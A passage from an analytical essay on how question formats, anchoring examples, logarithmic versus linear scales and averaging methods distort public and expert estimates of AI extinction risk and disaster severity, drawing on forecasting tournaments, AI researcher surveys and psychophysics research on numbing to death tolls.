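In 2012, Shane Frederick and Daniel Mochon proposed scale distortion theory, in which many anchors change what the numbers on a scale seem to mean without changing what people believe. People who had just estimated a raccoon's weight gave a lower weight in pounds for a giraffe, but presumably they didn't picture a smaller giraffe. After people think about the few pounds a raccoon weighs, 1,000 pounds sounds like more, so a lower number seems enough for the same giraffe. In support of the theory, Frederick and Mochon found that the effect did not carry over to related judgments made on a different scale.

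Other psychologists think an anchor can change the belief too, because considering a number brings to mind reasons it might be right. A list of rare accidents might remind somebody that humanity has survived every year so far, which would be a reason to change the estimate.

If scale distortion explains the tournament results, the public held one opinion throughout, something like "extinction is very unlikely, and AI is responsible for a good part of the risk". For people used to the probabilities in election forecasts, 2% is a reasonable way to write "very unlikely". Compared with the odds of being struck by lightning or becoming president, 2% is far too high, and 1 in 30 million expresses the same opinion better. The stable ratio between the estimates for AI and for all causes fits this explanation. It would also fit if people had revised their beliefs about every cause of extinction by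 about the same factor, so it can't show which explanation is right.

If the theory is right, neither number is the public's real estimate, because the public's opinion was never precise enough to match either one. Under the two-stage account of answering, only the response function changed, not the judgment.

### "5%" as a word for small

A person can also use a low percentage as a figure of speech, without any anchor. Karger suspects that people who give a low number often don't know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000. He mentions a podcast interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she had to be an optimist about the chance of AI causing extinction. As he recalls it, the interviewer asked whether that meant zero, and Khan said no, maybe 15%.

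If people can answer 15% to express optimism, an answer of 5% on a questionnaire could mean that the respondent believes the chance is one in twenty, or only that they would rather not say "impossible". These two meanings are indistinguishable in the data but have opposite implications for policy, since someone who truly believed in a one in twenty chance of extinction would presumably support very expensive precautions.

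The definition of extinction may add to the confusion. Grilo pointed out in a comment to the institute that leaving only 5,000 survivors means killing 99.99994% of humanity, and guessed that many forecasters were picturing losses of 99% to 99.99%. A respondent may therefore give a sincere and careful estimate for a less severe event than the one in the question.

### "50%" as "don't know"

Some people write 50% because they have no idea what the probability is, as Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin described in *Fifty-Fifty = 50%?* (1999). In everyday speech, "it's fifty-fifty" can be a way of declining to give a probability, and respondents carry this habit over to surveys. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin found more of these answers when people had to supply a number themselves than when they could mark one on a printed scale of percentages.

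In AI survey results, a 50% answer that means "don't know" looks the same as one from a person who splits the probability equally between "yes" and "no". Researchers need to fix the two differently. Adding categories should lower the answer of someone who splits the probability equally, whereas someone who means "don't know" mainly needs a way to say so.

These answers can raise a mean considerably. If one respondent in ten writes 50% to mean "don't know", those answers add 5 percentage points to the mean. Such answers affect a median less. If 20% of a sample write 50% and everyone else answers lower, the median of the whole sample is the 62.5th percentile of the people who had an opinion. That could raise the median from 1% to 2% or 3%. It couldn't raise the median from 1 in 30 million to 2% unless the people with opinions were split between tiny numbers and ordinary percentages.

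The coin in the list of examples may have discouraged the habit, because "1 in 2" next to a coin flip is clearly a claim about how often something happens.

### Whether experts would move as far

When Karger gave his interview in September 2024, the institute had tried the "1 in X" version only on the public. It had not yet repeated the experiment with superforecasters or experts, so nobody knew how much the tournament's main results depended on asking for percentages.

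One of the institute's employees, speaking personally, expected the effect to be smaller for both groups. Most of the experts already had considered views about extinction before the tournament, so the format should influence their answers less. Superforecasters are used to working with probabilities, so a switch from percentages to odds should also affect them less. Their median of 0.38% for AI-caused extinction partly supports this, since it means at least half of them gave answers below 1%.

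Some evidence also suggests that skilled forecasters' fine distinctions carry information. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum, which studies early warnings of mass atrocities, asked Barbara Mellers and Jeffrey Friedman about the results of a paper they co-wrote on geopolitical forecasts. Mellers replied that forecasts lose accuracy when forecasters have to use words or a scale with too few categories. Friedman added that the gains from precision were especially large for very rare events. Still, superforecasters mostly earned their reputation on questions chosen to have a likelihood between 10% and 90%, and the "rare" events in that research were not as rare as 1 in 30 million.

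Even experts can find it hard to express probabilities in their own field. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes an attempt to get probabilities from specialists in cancer of the oesophagus. The specialists were uncomfortable marking probabilities on a line from 0 to 1 because it gave them so little to go by, and they tended to space their marks in a visually pleasing way. The researchers then asked them to imagine 100 patients with particular characteristics, which the specialists found extremely difficult because the cancer is so uncommon in the Netherlands. AI researchers are unlikely to find it easier to picture 30 million futures.

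The new format could affect forecasters much less than the public and still change their answers greatly. A critic of the tournament asked what would happen if it lowered the superforecasters' answers by three orders of magnitude and the experts' by four, compared with nearly six for the public. The superforecasters' 0.38% for AI would become about 1 in 260,000, and the experts' 3% about 1 in 330,000. The experts' estimate, which was eight times the superforecasters' in percentages, would then be slightly lower than theirs.

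Slovic and Monahan's study of clinicians comes closest to testing this. The list with small probabilities cut the clinicians' mean estimate of violence by about half and the volunteers' by nearly three quarters. Professional experience weakened the effect but was far from eliminating it.

### Grace's defence of the 5%

The result raises a concern about the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, whose respondents answered in percentages, with medians of 5% or 10% for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. In the AI Impacts FAQ, Katja Grace, who led the survey, considers the possibility that researchers who write 5% mean something like 0.01% or 0.000001%, but thinks it unlikely to be a big issue.

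Her simplest argument is about rounding. Someone who believes the chance is 0.0001% and feels obliged to enter a whole number would naturally write 0% or 1%, and it is hard to see how they would get to 5%. She wouldn't be surprised if many of the survey's 0% and 1% answers should be tiny fractions of a percent, but correcting them would leave the median unchanged and barely affect the mean.

This is convincing against rounding but less convincing against the use of 5% as a figure of speech, because a person who says 5% to mean "unlikely, but take it seriously" isn't rounding an estimate.

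She also points out that many respondents gave answers of 10%, 50% or more. If 5% really means less than 1%, she asks, does 10% mean less than 2%, and what does 50% mean? It would be strange if all these higher answers came from confused people who meant minuscule numbers. It would also be strange if the higher answers were sincere but the 5% answers really meant less than 1%, because hardly anyone would then hold a view in between.

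The argument rules out dividing everybody's answer by 600,000, which would turn a sincere 50% into less than 1 in a million. A split between sincere and figurative answers seems less strange to me than to Grace.

AI researchers may fall into two camps, those who worry about extinction and those who dismiss it, with few people in between. On the question about AI advances in general, 53% of respondents answered below 10%. If all of them meant a chance close to zero, the median, which journalists usually quote, would fall from 5% to nearly zero. The mean would fall from 16.2% to no less than 10.9%, because those answers contribute at most 0.53 × 10 = 5.3 points. With answers distributed this way, the error would lower the mean proportionally much less than the median.

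Grace also points out that the enormous drop is surprising and, to her knowledge, has been observed only once. Even if such drops turned out to be common among people with a strong quantitative education, researchers would still have to find out whether the lower answers were more reliable than the usual ones. The institute's later round with a shorter list of examples is a partial repetition, but it came from the same public survey, so it doesn't show how AI researchers would answer.

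Finally, if exposure to other rare events permanently lowered people's estimates, she would expect those who think about the question outside surveys to cut their probabilities drastically. But in the 2023 survey, the researchers who had thought most about how machines smarter than people would affect society gave probabilities similar to or somewhat higher than those of the rest. Those who had thought about it a little or very little had a median of 5%, the same as the whole group.

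This is decent evidence that people don't abandon the 5% as soon as they reflect on it. But researchers who find the danger plausible have more reason to keep thinking about it, while those who find it silly stop. That would produce higher estimates among those who have thought about it most, even if reflection lowered everyone's estimate. A researcher could also spend years thinking about AI without comparing its risk with that of lightning or asking whether 5% is the right order of magnitude.

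### A two-by-two experiment

Researchers could separate the effect of the format from the effect of the examples by randomly assigning people to four versions of the question. Two versions would ask for a percentage and two for "1 in X". Within each pair, one version would list common events and the other rare ones, with their probabilities in the same format as the answer.

The institute didn't try the two informative combinations. In the version with percentages and rare events, respondents would read that the lifetime chance of dying from lightning is 0.0003% and that a newborn's chance of becoming president is 0.00001%. In the version with "1 in X" and common events, they would read that a coin lands tails 1 time in 2, that a die lands on five 1 time in 6, and that the lifetime chance of dying in a car accident is about 1 in 100.

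The table shows the median answers for AI-caused extinction expected under each explanation, if the public's original answers of 2% and 1 in 30 million are the two extremes and repeated asking has no effect. In the last column, the format and the examples each lower the answer by a factor of about 775, the square root of the 600,000-fold ratio between those two answers.

| Version | Only the format matters | Only the examples matter | Both matter equally |
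|---|---|---|---|
| Percentages, common events | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Percentages, rare events | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 1 in 39,000 |
| "1 in X", common events | 1 in 30 million | 2% | 1 in 39,000 |
| "1 in X", rare events | 1 in 30 million | 1 in 30 million | 1 in 30 million |

Each person would answer only once, which removes the effect of repeated asking. If that effect was large in the original survey, the median in the bottom row should be well above 1 in 30 million. Two more groups, one for each format, should see no examples, because a list of common events could raise answers and a list of rare ones could lower them.

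The experiment wouldn't need an especially large sample. If individual answers have a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude, researchers with 912 people in the four main groups would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the format or the examples as small as a factor of four. With only 80 experts, they could detect a factor of about 80. They would miss an effect like the one on Slovic and Monahan's clinicians, but would easily detect one even half as large, in orders of magnitude, as the effect on the public.

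All the groups could then answer the same question, with no probabilities in it, such as how much the government should spend on preventing extinction. Karger says people's views about what to do might vary a lot with the format, or not at all. If the groups' probabilities differed by a factor of thousands but their views on spending were the same, scale distortion would be the natural explanation. Researchers could also show people from the original survey both of their answers and ask which one they would keep.

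### Judging which format is more accurate

Even a perfect version of this experiment would show only what changes people's answers, not that the rare examples had corrected an exaggeration, and there is reason to doubt that they did. *The Improbability Scale*, a proposal for writing small probabilities more conveniently, puts the chance that a star explodes close enough to Earth to have significant biological effects at the equivalent of about 1 in 630 million per year, or 1 in 8 million between 2022 and 2100. The public's median for extinction from every cause combined, including nuclear war, pandemics and AI, was about half that 1 in 8 million chance. The comparison isn't exact, because a nearby supernova might not kill everyone, but few respondents would probably defend their answer after seeing it.

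This does not make 5% right either. In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT*, written with the institute, Morris (2023) explains why estimates of tiny probabilities can be too low or too high. People usually ignore very unlikely events, in effect treating their chance as zero, but give them too much weight when a researcher asks them to think about them. Asking the question may therefore create part of the worry that the survey measures.

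Researchers can measure accuracy directly by asking about events whose frequency they know. Karger suggests asking people in different formats for the chance that a person dies from lightning, a bee sting or a falling fridge, and checking the answers against the records. His colleague Pavel Atanasov was leading a large experiment of this type in 2024. It had a few hundred participants so far, and some methods were producing more accurate forecasts of unlikely events than others, but Karger did not name them and wasn't sure the result would hold up. The Forecasting Research Institute also planned to test top forecasters in simulated worlds, where the researchers know the true probabilities. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, which appeared after July 2025, still listed methods for improving low-probability forecasts as "coming soon".

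That review contains some evidence about accuracy, since 38 of the tournament's questions had been settled by then. The public sample's accuracy on them was at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament's participants, so neither of its medians for extinction deserves much weight as a forecast. Among the participants, accuracy on these questions was almost unrelated to beliefs about long-term risks.

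Low forecasts were accurate on some subjects but not on AI. A simple rule that predicted no change beat the typical forecaster, partly because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen. But AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which superforecasters had given only a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. Four related questions are a small sample, and progress in mathematics is very different from extinction, but these results make it risky to assume that the format producing the lowest probability for AI is removing a bias.

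## Linear and logarithmic scales

On a linear scale, equal steps add equal amounts, so the step from 1% to 2% is as long as the step from 50% to 51%. On a logarithmic scale, equal steps multiply by equal factors, so the step from 0.01% to 0.1% is as long as the step from 1% to 10%. The "1 in X" format in the Forecasting Research Institute's public survey resembled a logarithmic scale, since an answer ten times smaller needed only one more digit. Researchers also have to choose between the two scales when they ask about death tolls, which cover nearly ten orders of magnitude.

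### The laws of Weber, Fechner and Stevens

In the 1830s Ernst Heinrich Weber found that people notice a change in a weight only if it is a large enough fraction of the weight they are already holding. Someone who can just tell 105 grams from 100 will need about 210 grams to notice a difference from 200. If *I* is the intensity of a stimulus and Δ*I* is the smallest change a person notices, Weber's law is that Δ*I*/*I* stays constant, at 5% in this example. The law is approximate. It fails for very weak stimuli and often for very strong ones.

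Gustav Fechner derived a scale of sensation from this in 1860 by assuming that every just noticeable change feels equally large. Starting from 100 grams, the steps lead to 105, 110.25 and about 115.8 grams. Each step multiplies the weight by 1.05 but adds the same amount of sensation, so sensation grows with the logarithm of the stimulus:

*S* = *c* log(*I*/*I*₀)

Here *I*₀ is the weakest stimulus the person can detect and *c* is a constant. Fechner assumed that the steps feel equal without measuring how heavy the weights felt, and later psychologists questioned this assumption.

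S. S. Stevens, who also devised the classification of ordinal, interval and ratio scales, tried to measure sensation directly. He asked people to give numbers in proportion to how strong a stimulus seemed, which is called magnitude estimation, and found that the answers fitted a power law:

*S* = *kI*ⁿ

The exponent *n* depends on the sense. *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues, 1996) gives the example of brightness, which has an exponent of 0.5, so a light four times as intense looks twice as bright. The exponent is about 1 for the length of a line and about 3.5 for electric shocks, so doubling the current makes a shock feel about 11 times as strong. Critics objected that Stevens averaged the answers of people who differed widely, and that the numbers people give may not be proportional to what they feel.

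Category ratings plotted against magnitude estimates of the same things form a curve that flattens toward the top. Stevens and Eugene Galanter showed this in 1957 for qualities that vary in amount, such as loudness and heaviness. For example, someone might give three sounds magnitude estimates of 10, 50 and 90, but rate them 1, 5 and 7 on a seven-point scale. The middle sound is halfway between the other two in the estimates, but two thirds of the way up in the ratings. Stevens argued that people use more of the categories on weak stimuli because they find them easier to tell apart. Under Parducci's range-frequency theory, the curve should also be more pronounced when most of the items are small.

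If people judge severity the way they judge loudness, their ratings from 1 to 5 will place the worst AI outcomes closer to the moderate ones than their magnitude estimates would. This wouldn't show that the ratings are wrong, because it is equally possible that people exaggerate when they can choose any number.

### Diminishing sensitivity to deaths

People's reactions to deaths seem to level off in a similar way. In the British Academy Review (2010), the psychologist Christopher Olivola asks readers to imagine one news story about 10 deaths and another about 1,000. Most people would feel worse about the 1,000 deaths, but not 100 times worse. If ten more people died in each event, the rise from 10 to 20 would seem huge and the rise from 1,000 to 1,010 trivial.

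Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues call this psychophysical numbing. They cite an experiment in which the perceived size of a war's death toll followed Stevens's law with an exponent of 0.32, so nine times as many deaths seemed only about twice as many. They report about three times, but that would require an exponent of 0.5. The exponent rose to 0.99 when the researchers presented the same totals as deaths per day instead of deaths per war, so the numbing almost disappeared.

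Outside the laboratory, *Public risk perception and emotion on Twitter during the Covid-19 pandemic* compares Twitter users' reactions to deaths with countries' daily death counts, and reports exponents between 0.085 and 0.36. With those exponents, ten times as many deaths would make the reaction 1.2 to 2.3 times as strong. Some of this flattening may be because people got tired of the subject as the pandemic went on.

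Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues tested whether numbing affects decisions about saving lives. They asked 162 students to consider sending a plane that could purify enough water to keep about 1,500 sick refugees alive each day, in refugee camps of 11,000 or 250,000 people. For the small camps, the students rated the benefit at 6.46 on a scale from 0 to 8 and chose to send the plane 93% of the time. For the large camps, the figures were 4.54 and 59%. These results leave out the 17% of students who thought the plane would save substantially more lives in a small camp, because their preference for small camps might have been reasonable.

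In another of the team's experiments, 165 students decided how many lives a treatment would have to save to deserve $10 million. The treatments were for diseases that killed 15,000, 160,000 and 290,000 people a year. About 65% of the students required more lives saved when the disease was deadlier, and their median requirement rose from 9,000 to 60,000 to 100,000. Another 28% gave the same number for every disease, with a median of 100.

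The same students showed much less numbing when they saw side by side how many lives each treatment would save. More than 60% then ranked the treatments by the number of lives saved, and about 16% ranked them by the proportion. (The paper's shares for this task add up to about 110%, so at least one must be wrong.) The experiments concern the value of saving lives, which differs somewhat from the severity of a disaster, but they suggest that numbing depends heavily on how researchers present the numbers.

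*Compassion Fade* proposes that the value people place on saving lives may sometimes even fall as the number of victims grows. If this happened in a survey about AI, respondents could rate a larger disaster as less severe than a smaller one, and no spacing of the scale would correct the order.

### The death tolls people remember

In 2009, Olivola and Namika Sagara proposed that numbing occurs because people judge a death toll by recalling other tolls and working out what share of them it equals or exceeds. Suppose someone recalls ten events, which killed 1, 2, 4, 5, 8, 15, 40, 300, 3,000 and 200,000 people. A toll of 10 exceeds five of the ten, so it scores 50%, and a toll of 20 scores 60%. Tolls of 1,000 and 1,010 both score 80%.

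This is like the rank part of Parducci's theory, except that the other items come from memory instead of the questionnaire. It produces numbing only if people remember many small death tolls and few large ones. *Searching Choices* (Moat, Olivola and colleagues, 2016) describes how Olivola and Sagara checked this. They collected the death tolls of natural and industrial disasters from 2003 to 2007. They also counted the articles in Google's news archive with headlines such as "10 people died" and "11 people died", and asked participants to recall deadly events and estimate how many people had died. Small tolls were far more common than large ones in all three sets of data. Large disasters received more coverage than their frequency alone would predict, but not enough to change the pattern.

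Olivola and Sagara also found that changing the death tolls participants saw changed their willingness to take risks with lives. In a survey of four countries, sensitivity to additional deaths fell off more as the toll rose in Japan and the United States than in India and Indonesia, where large disasters are more common. The countries differ in many other ways, so the experiment is better evidence for the theory than the survey is.

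Under this theory, an AI catastrophe that killed one million people and one that killed eight billion would both score 100% in the example above, because both death tolls exceed everything on the list. Someone who knows more history would add the 1918 influenza pandemic and the world wars, but no remembered event has killed a billion people. Anyone who judged severity purely by rank would therefore find all death tolls above the largest remembered one equally bad. Including a larger hypothetical disaster in the survey for comparison might change this.

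*The Risks We Dread* proposes instead that people are particularly sensitive to events that could kill about as many people as there are in their social circle. Its estimates of that number range from a few dozen to about 200. If this is right, people's reactions change most at death tolls far below those that distinguish one AI catastrophe from another.

### A slider from one death to eight billion

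Suppose a survey asks how many people an AI disaster would kill, and respondents answer by dragging a marker along a line from 1 to 8 billion. For *d* deaths, the marker's position as a share of the line is:

linear slider: approximately *d*/(8 billion)

logarithmic slider: log *d*/log(8 billion)

The table's last column shows how bad each death toll would seem, as a share of how bad eight billion deaths would seem, if the exponent of 0.32 from the war experiment applied to every toll. This is a large extrapolation, because no war has killed billions of people.

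| Deaths | Position on linear slider | Position on logarithmic slider | Perceived size if *n* = 0.32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.00001% | 30% | 0.6% |
| 1 million | 0.0125% | 61% | 6% |
| 100 million | 1.25% | 81% | 25% |
| 800 million | 10% | 90% | 48% |
| 6.4 billion (80% of humanity) | 80% | 99% | 93% |
| 8 billion | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A linear slider squeezes small and middling harms together. If the line is 1,000 pixels long, each pixel covers eight million deaths, so an accident that kills one person and a virus that kills a million would share a position. On the logarithmic slider, they would be 61% of the line apart. That slider would also separate two million deaths (at 64% of the line) from two billion (at 94%), both of which fall in the top category of the scale that Saeri and colleagues gave their Delphi panel.

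But a logarithmic slider can make vast differences look modest. Going from 1 million to 100 million deaths adds 99 million deaths but covers 20% of the line, the same distance as going from 1 to 100. Going from 80% of humanity dead to everyone dead adds 1.6 billion deaths. That covers 20% of the linear slider but only about 1% of the logarithmic one.

Careless answers also produce different errors on the two sliders. Missing the intended position by 5% of the line changes the answer by 400 million deaths on the linear slider and by a factor of about three on the logarithmic one. The linear error is far worse for most AI disasters, but not for the very largest. On the logarithmic slider, someone who meant two billion deaths could report anything from 640 million to 6.3 billion.

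Respondents who pay more attention to position than to numbers would give very different answers on the two sliders, because the middle of the linear slider is four billion deaths and the middle of the logarithmic slider is about 89,000. In Slovic and Monahan's study, clinicians ranked patients similarly on two lists of probabilities but reported very different numbers, which suggests that even professionals sometimes answer by position. A logarithmic slider also cannot include zero, which has no logarithm, so respondents who expect no deaths would need a separate box to tick.

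The exponent of 0.32 only partly supports the argument that a logarithmic slider is more natural because people's reactions to deaths level off, though Fechner's law would support it. With that exponent, a billion deaths would seem about nine times as bad as a million, but a billion is only one and a half times as far along the logarithmic slider.

A slider that matched people's reactions perfectly might still be a bad way to measure severity. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues argue that, in most circumstances, saving a life has the same value however many other people are in danger. On that view, severity is proportional to the number of deaths, and numbing to large death tolls is an error that researchers should not build into a survey's scale. They could instead ask for the number of deaths and decide afterwards how to weigh them, but this works only if deaths are the right thing to count.

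### Whether extinction is only a larger death toll

Near the top of the range, many people think something other than deaths matters more. The philosopher Derek Parfit, for example, thought that going from 99% of humanity dead to everyone dead is worse than going from no deaths to 99%, because humanity's future would be lost. He expected most people to disagree.

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested this with three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills 100%. They chose 80% to make recovery more plausible. Participants ranked the outcomes from best to worst. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then said which difference was greater, that between no catastrophe and 80% dead or that between 80% and 100% dead. The researchers counted people who chose the second difference as finding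 extinction "uniquely bad".

Each of the 1,251 British participants was randomly given one of five versions of the question. The first was the plain question. The second replaced people with zebras, and the third replaced death with sterilisation, to see whether participants would think less about the immediate victims. In the fourth, participants were asked to remember the long-term consequences and told that humanity could recover from anything short of extinction. In the fifth, humanity would have a very long future "better than today in every conceivable way" unless it went extinct.

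The team repeated all five versions with 855 Americans, and two of them with 196 Oxford students and 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. The table gives the share of participants with the expected ranking who found extinction uniquely bad.

| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
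| Plain question | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras instead of people | 44% | 35% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Sterilisation instead of death | 47% | 29% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Reminder of long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Very long and happy future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Parfit was right about how most people would answer the plain question. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate deaths and neglect the future, and that the plain answers may not reflect their considered views. Two findings support this. The reminder more than doubled the percentage of people in both countries who found extinction uniquely bad, and people who did better on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to find it so. The sterilisation version is weaker evidence because its effect in the American sample was not statistically significant.

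But the reminder may have both prompted reflection and suggested that long-term consequences ought to affect the answer. Schwarz's work on surveys as conversations implies that some respondents will follow such a suggestion. The version with a happy future tells people outright that the future will be good, which they may not believe. Its results show that people's judgments depend on how good they expect the future to be, but don't show how good they expect it to be when nobody tells them.

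People who find extinction uniquely bad would need more than half of a slider for the difference between 80% dead and everyone dead, but that difference takes up 20% of the linear slider and 1% of the logarithmic one. Stevens's law could explain their answer only with an exponent above 3.1, close to the one for electric shocks. It seems more likely that they are counting something other than deaths. Schubert and colleagues quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that humanity's future could contain at least 10¹⁶ lives. If the sliders ran to 10¹⁶ lives lost instead of eight billion deaths, a catastrophe that killed 80% of humanity would be at 0.00006% on the linear slider and 61% on the logarithmic one. People who don't count future generations would not use the part of either slider beyond eight billion.

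Not everyone considers human extinction, the worst end of the scale, to be the worst outcome. In an earlier part of the research, only 78% of 183 Americans called it bad.

Deaths can also be an incomplete measure for smaller disasters. In *When Dread Risks Are More Dreadful than Continuous Risks*, Bodemer, Ruggeri and Galesic (2013) simulated populations that lost the same number of people either all at once or gradually. A sudden loss reduced the population more over time than a gradual one, and they expected the difference to be especially large when the victims were children and young adults, who would have had children later. An AI-assisted pandemic and a slow rise in accidents could therefore have equal death tolls but different long-term effects.

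### Risk ladders and the magnifier scale

Public health agencies use risk ladders to explain risks that differ by several orders of magnitude. A risk ladder is a vertical chart with the largest risks at the top, and each rung often represents a multiple of the risk on the rung below. In 1994 Peter Sandman, Neil Weinstein and Paul Miller asked homeowners to imagine that a test had found radon or asbestos in their homes, and showed them the result on a ladder. Homeowners found the same risk more threatening when it was placed higher on the ladder. A ladder makes it easy to see which risk is larger, but people also judge the danger by the height of the rung, which depends on where the designer starts and ends the ladder.

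Steven Woloshin and colleagues designed a magnifier scale, a line from 0 to 100% that is logarithmic only below 1%, where a picture of a magnifying glass is drawn over it. They tested it on 100 veterans and family members and 107 university staff and students, who estimated the chances of six events on this scale, on two ordinary linear scales, and as "1 in X".

The median estimate of the chance of having sextuplets was about 1 in 100 on the linear scale and 1 in 100,000 on the magnifier. The linear estimate is far too high, since it implies that a school with 500 families would have about five sets of sextuplets. The magnifier didn't affect estimates for common events such as catching a cold. People's estimates agreed with their own rankings of the events, and with their answers two weeks later, about as well on the magnifier as on the linear scales.

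The "1 in X" format did worst on every criterion, and the researchers concluded that people find it very difficult to use. This is another reason to doubt that the public's median answer in that format for extinction caused by AI, 1 in 30 million, measured opinion better than 2% did.

Later research was less favourable to the magnifier. *Comparing the Standard Rating Scale and the Magnifier Scale for Assessing Risk* (Gurmankin, Helweg-Larsen and colleagues, 2005) reports an experiment with 463 students in which the magnifier lowered estimates for likely events as well as unlikely ones. It also lowered estimates for likely events among another 105 students and among 222 patients with high blood pressure, who judged their own chances of a heart attack and a stroke. The magnifying glass might make people think that small answers are normal, as a list with many options below 10% does.

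In the experiment with 463 students, the difference between the scales disappeared when Gurmankin and colleagues gave the students numerical information about the risks. Nobody can provide such information about AI catastrophes, so a magnifier scale could lower respondents' estimates of how likely every catastrophe is, including any that are likely.

### How people read logarithmic graphs

Respondents can't use a logarithmic slider properly unless they understand that each step multiplies the number of deaths. Researchers could test this kind of understanding during the COVID-19 pandemic because newspapers were publishing the same death counts on both linear and logarithmic graphs.

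In *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020) randomly showed about 2,000 US residents either a linear or a logarithmic graph and asked in which of two periods deaths had increased more. About 84% answered correctly with the linear graph and 41% with the logarithmic one. For a similar question about an invented infection, which nobody could have read about, the figures were 92% and 10%. The 10% is well below what guessing would produce, so people must have been misreading the graph. They probably saw the curve flatten and thought fewer people were dying.

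The participants also forecast the total number of deaths a week later. According to the team's summary, *People Do Not Understand Logarithmic Graphs Used to Visualize COVID-19* (2020), the average forecast was 71,250 among those who saw the logarithmic graph and 63,429 among those who saw the linear one. The actual number was 54,256. The two groups were about equally confident, so no one could have used confidence to tell who had misread the graph.

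It is less clear whether the graphs changed people's attitudes. Romano and colleagues report that people who saw the linear graph were more worried about the health crisis and wanted businesses to stay closed longer. But a simple comparison of the groups showed no clear difference on any of the four policy questions, and only weak evidence of a difference in worry. The policy effects appeared after the team adjusted for other variables, including whether people understood the graph. The type of graph strongly affected understanding, so adjusting for understanding could itself have created the differences.

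*Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens' Support* (Sevi, Mendoza Aviña and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar experiment with 2,500 Canadians, in which neither graph changed support for staying at home. Fifty-four per cent of participants answered 10 out of 10, which left little room for a dramatic graph to increase support. The graphs also made no difference to when people expected to return to work, a question which did not have this problem. Sevi and colleagues suggest that Canadians had already made up their minds or seen many graphs of both kinds. *Logarithmic Axis Graphs Distort Lay Judgment* (Ryan and Evers, 2020), however, found that logarithmic graphs made COVID-19 seem less dangerous and reduced support for measures against it. The effects were smaller among more educated people but did not disappear.

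Logarithmic graphs did better in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, where they helped people predict how an epidemic would develop. A quantity that grows by a constant percentage forms a straight line on a logarithmic graph, and people can extend a straight line by eye. Changing the range of the vertical axis also didn't affect their predictions on the logarithmic graph. Romano and colleagues showed people deaths that were no longer growing by a constant percentage, and their question about the two periods concerned the number of deaths added, which a linear graph displays directly. Logarithmic displays may therefore work well for questions about growth rates or ratios and badly for questions about differences. Ratios and differences both matter in a severity survey, because a pandemic that would kill 1,000 times as many people as a cyberattack would also kill nearly two billion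 more.

Expertise probably helps but doesn't guarantee a correct reading. Romano and colleagues cite earlier research in which even experts, including ecologists, had trouble with logarithmic graphs. AI researchers use such graphs constantly, so they may do better than the public, but someone who can read a graph of computing power may still lack an intuitive sense of the difference between 100 million deaths and a billion.

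### Logarithms before and after the answer

Researchers can also apply logarithms after the survey. If respondents type a number of deaths, the researcher can take the base-10 logarithm of each answer, which turns 1,000 into 3 and one million into 6. Averaging the logarithms and converting back gives a geometric mean, so this step affects the summary of the results, but it can't affect what people answered, and anyone with the data can undo it. A logarithmic slider may change the answer itself, and nobody can work out later what the same person would have typed.

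Taking logarithms afterwards also can't fix the problem with answers from a linear slider. On the slider with 1,000 pixels, moving the marker from the first pixel to the second changes the answer from one death to about eight million. The two answers differ by 6.9 orders of magnitude, so a slight hand movement could look like an enormous disagreement.

If researchers show respondents a logarithmic scale, they can label it in ordinary units and explain it beforehand. Rhodes, Savović and colleagues (2019), in *Adjusting trial results for biases in meta‐analysis*, asked 12 experts to mark on a logarithmic scale how much flaws in medical trials had distorted the results. The experts first did a practice exercise, and they could write down numbers beyond either end of the scale so that its limits would not influence them. Rhodes and colleagues did not compare the scale with a linear one, so it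 is uncertain how much these precautions helped. It is also uncertain whether the public could manage the same task, because the experts had all shown that they knew basic statistics.

The Delphi panel's scale looked like an ordinary rating from 1 to 5 but was partly logarithmic. For financial losses, levels 2, 3 and 4 each covered a hundredfold range. If every level did, the seemingly small reduction of 0.36 to 0.53 points in mean severity under pragmatic mitigations would correspond to dividing a typical loss by between 5 and 11. This is only a rough translation because the real scale is less regular, particularly at the top.

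None of the AI surveys described so far compared linear and logarithmic versions of a severity question. The Forecasting Research Institute's switch from percentages to "1 in X" comes closest, but that question was about probability, and the switch was not the only change to it. The evidence that a scale's spacing matters therefore comes from other subjects, such as sextuplets, radon and COVID-19.

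A survey could test whether people answer by the numbers on a slider or by the marker's position by randomly giving each respondent a linear or a logarithmic slider from one death to eight billion. If people read the numbers, both groups should report similar death tolls and put their markers in very different places. If they answer by position, the markers should be in similar places and the death tolls could differ by a factor of thousands.

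## Combining many answers into one figure

Survey reports usually give one figure for each risk, such as a mean rating, a median probability or a place in a ranking. The researcher's choice of figure can hide a distortion caused by the response scale or add a new one. For the same five forecasts of a catastrophe, one kind of average can be 9.2% and another 0.11%.

### Averaging severity levels

Saeri and colleagues ranked the risks in their Delphi study by mean severity, which treats the steps between levels as equal. But for deaths and injuries, moving from level 1 to level 2 means going from minor to more serious injuries, while moving from level 4 to level 5 means reaching a toll of between a million and eight billion.

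Suppose risk A is certain to kill 50 people, which puts it at level 3. Risk B has a 70% chance of negligible harm (level 1) and a 30% chance of catastrophe (level 5).

mean severity of A: 1 × 3 = 3.0

mean severity of B: 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 5 = 2.2

B ranks lower, yet its expected deaths are at least 0.3 × 1 million = 300,000, which is 6,000 times as many as A's. B would need a 50% chance of catastrophe to tie with A. If level 5 counted as 8 instead of 5, B would score 3.1 and rank above A.

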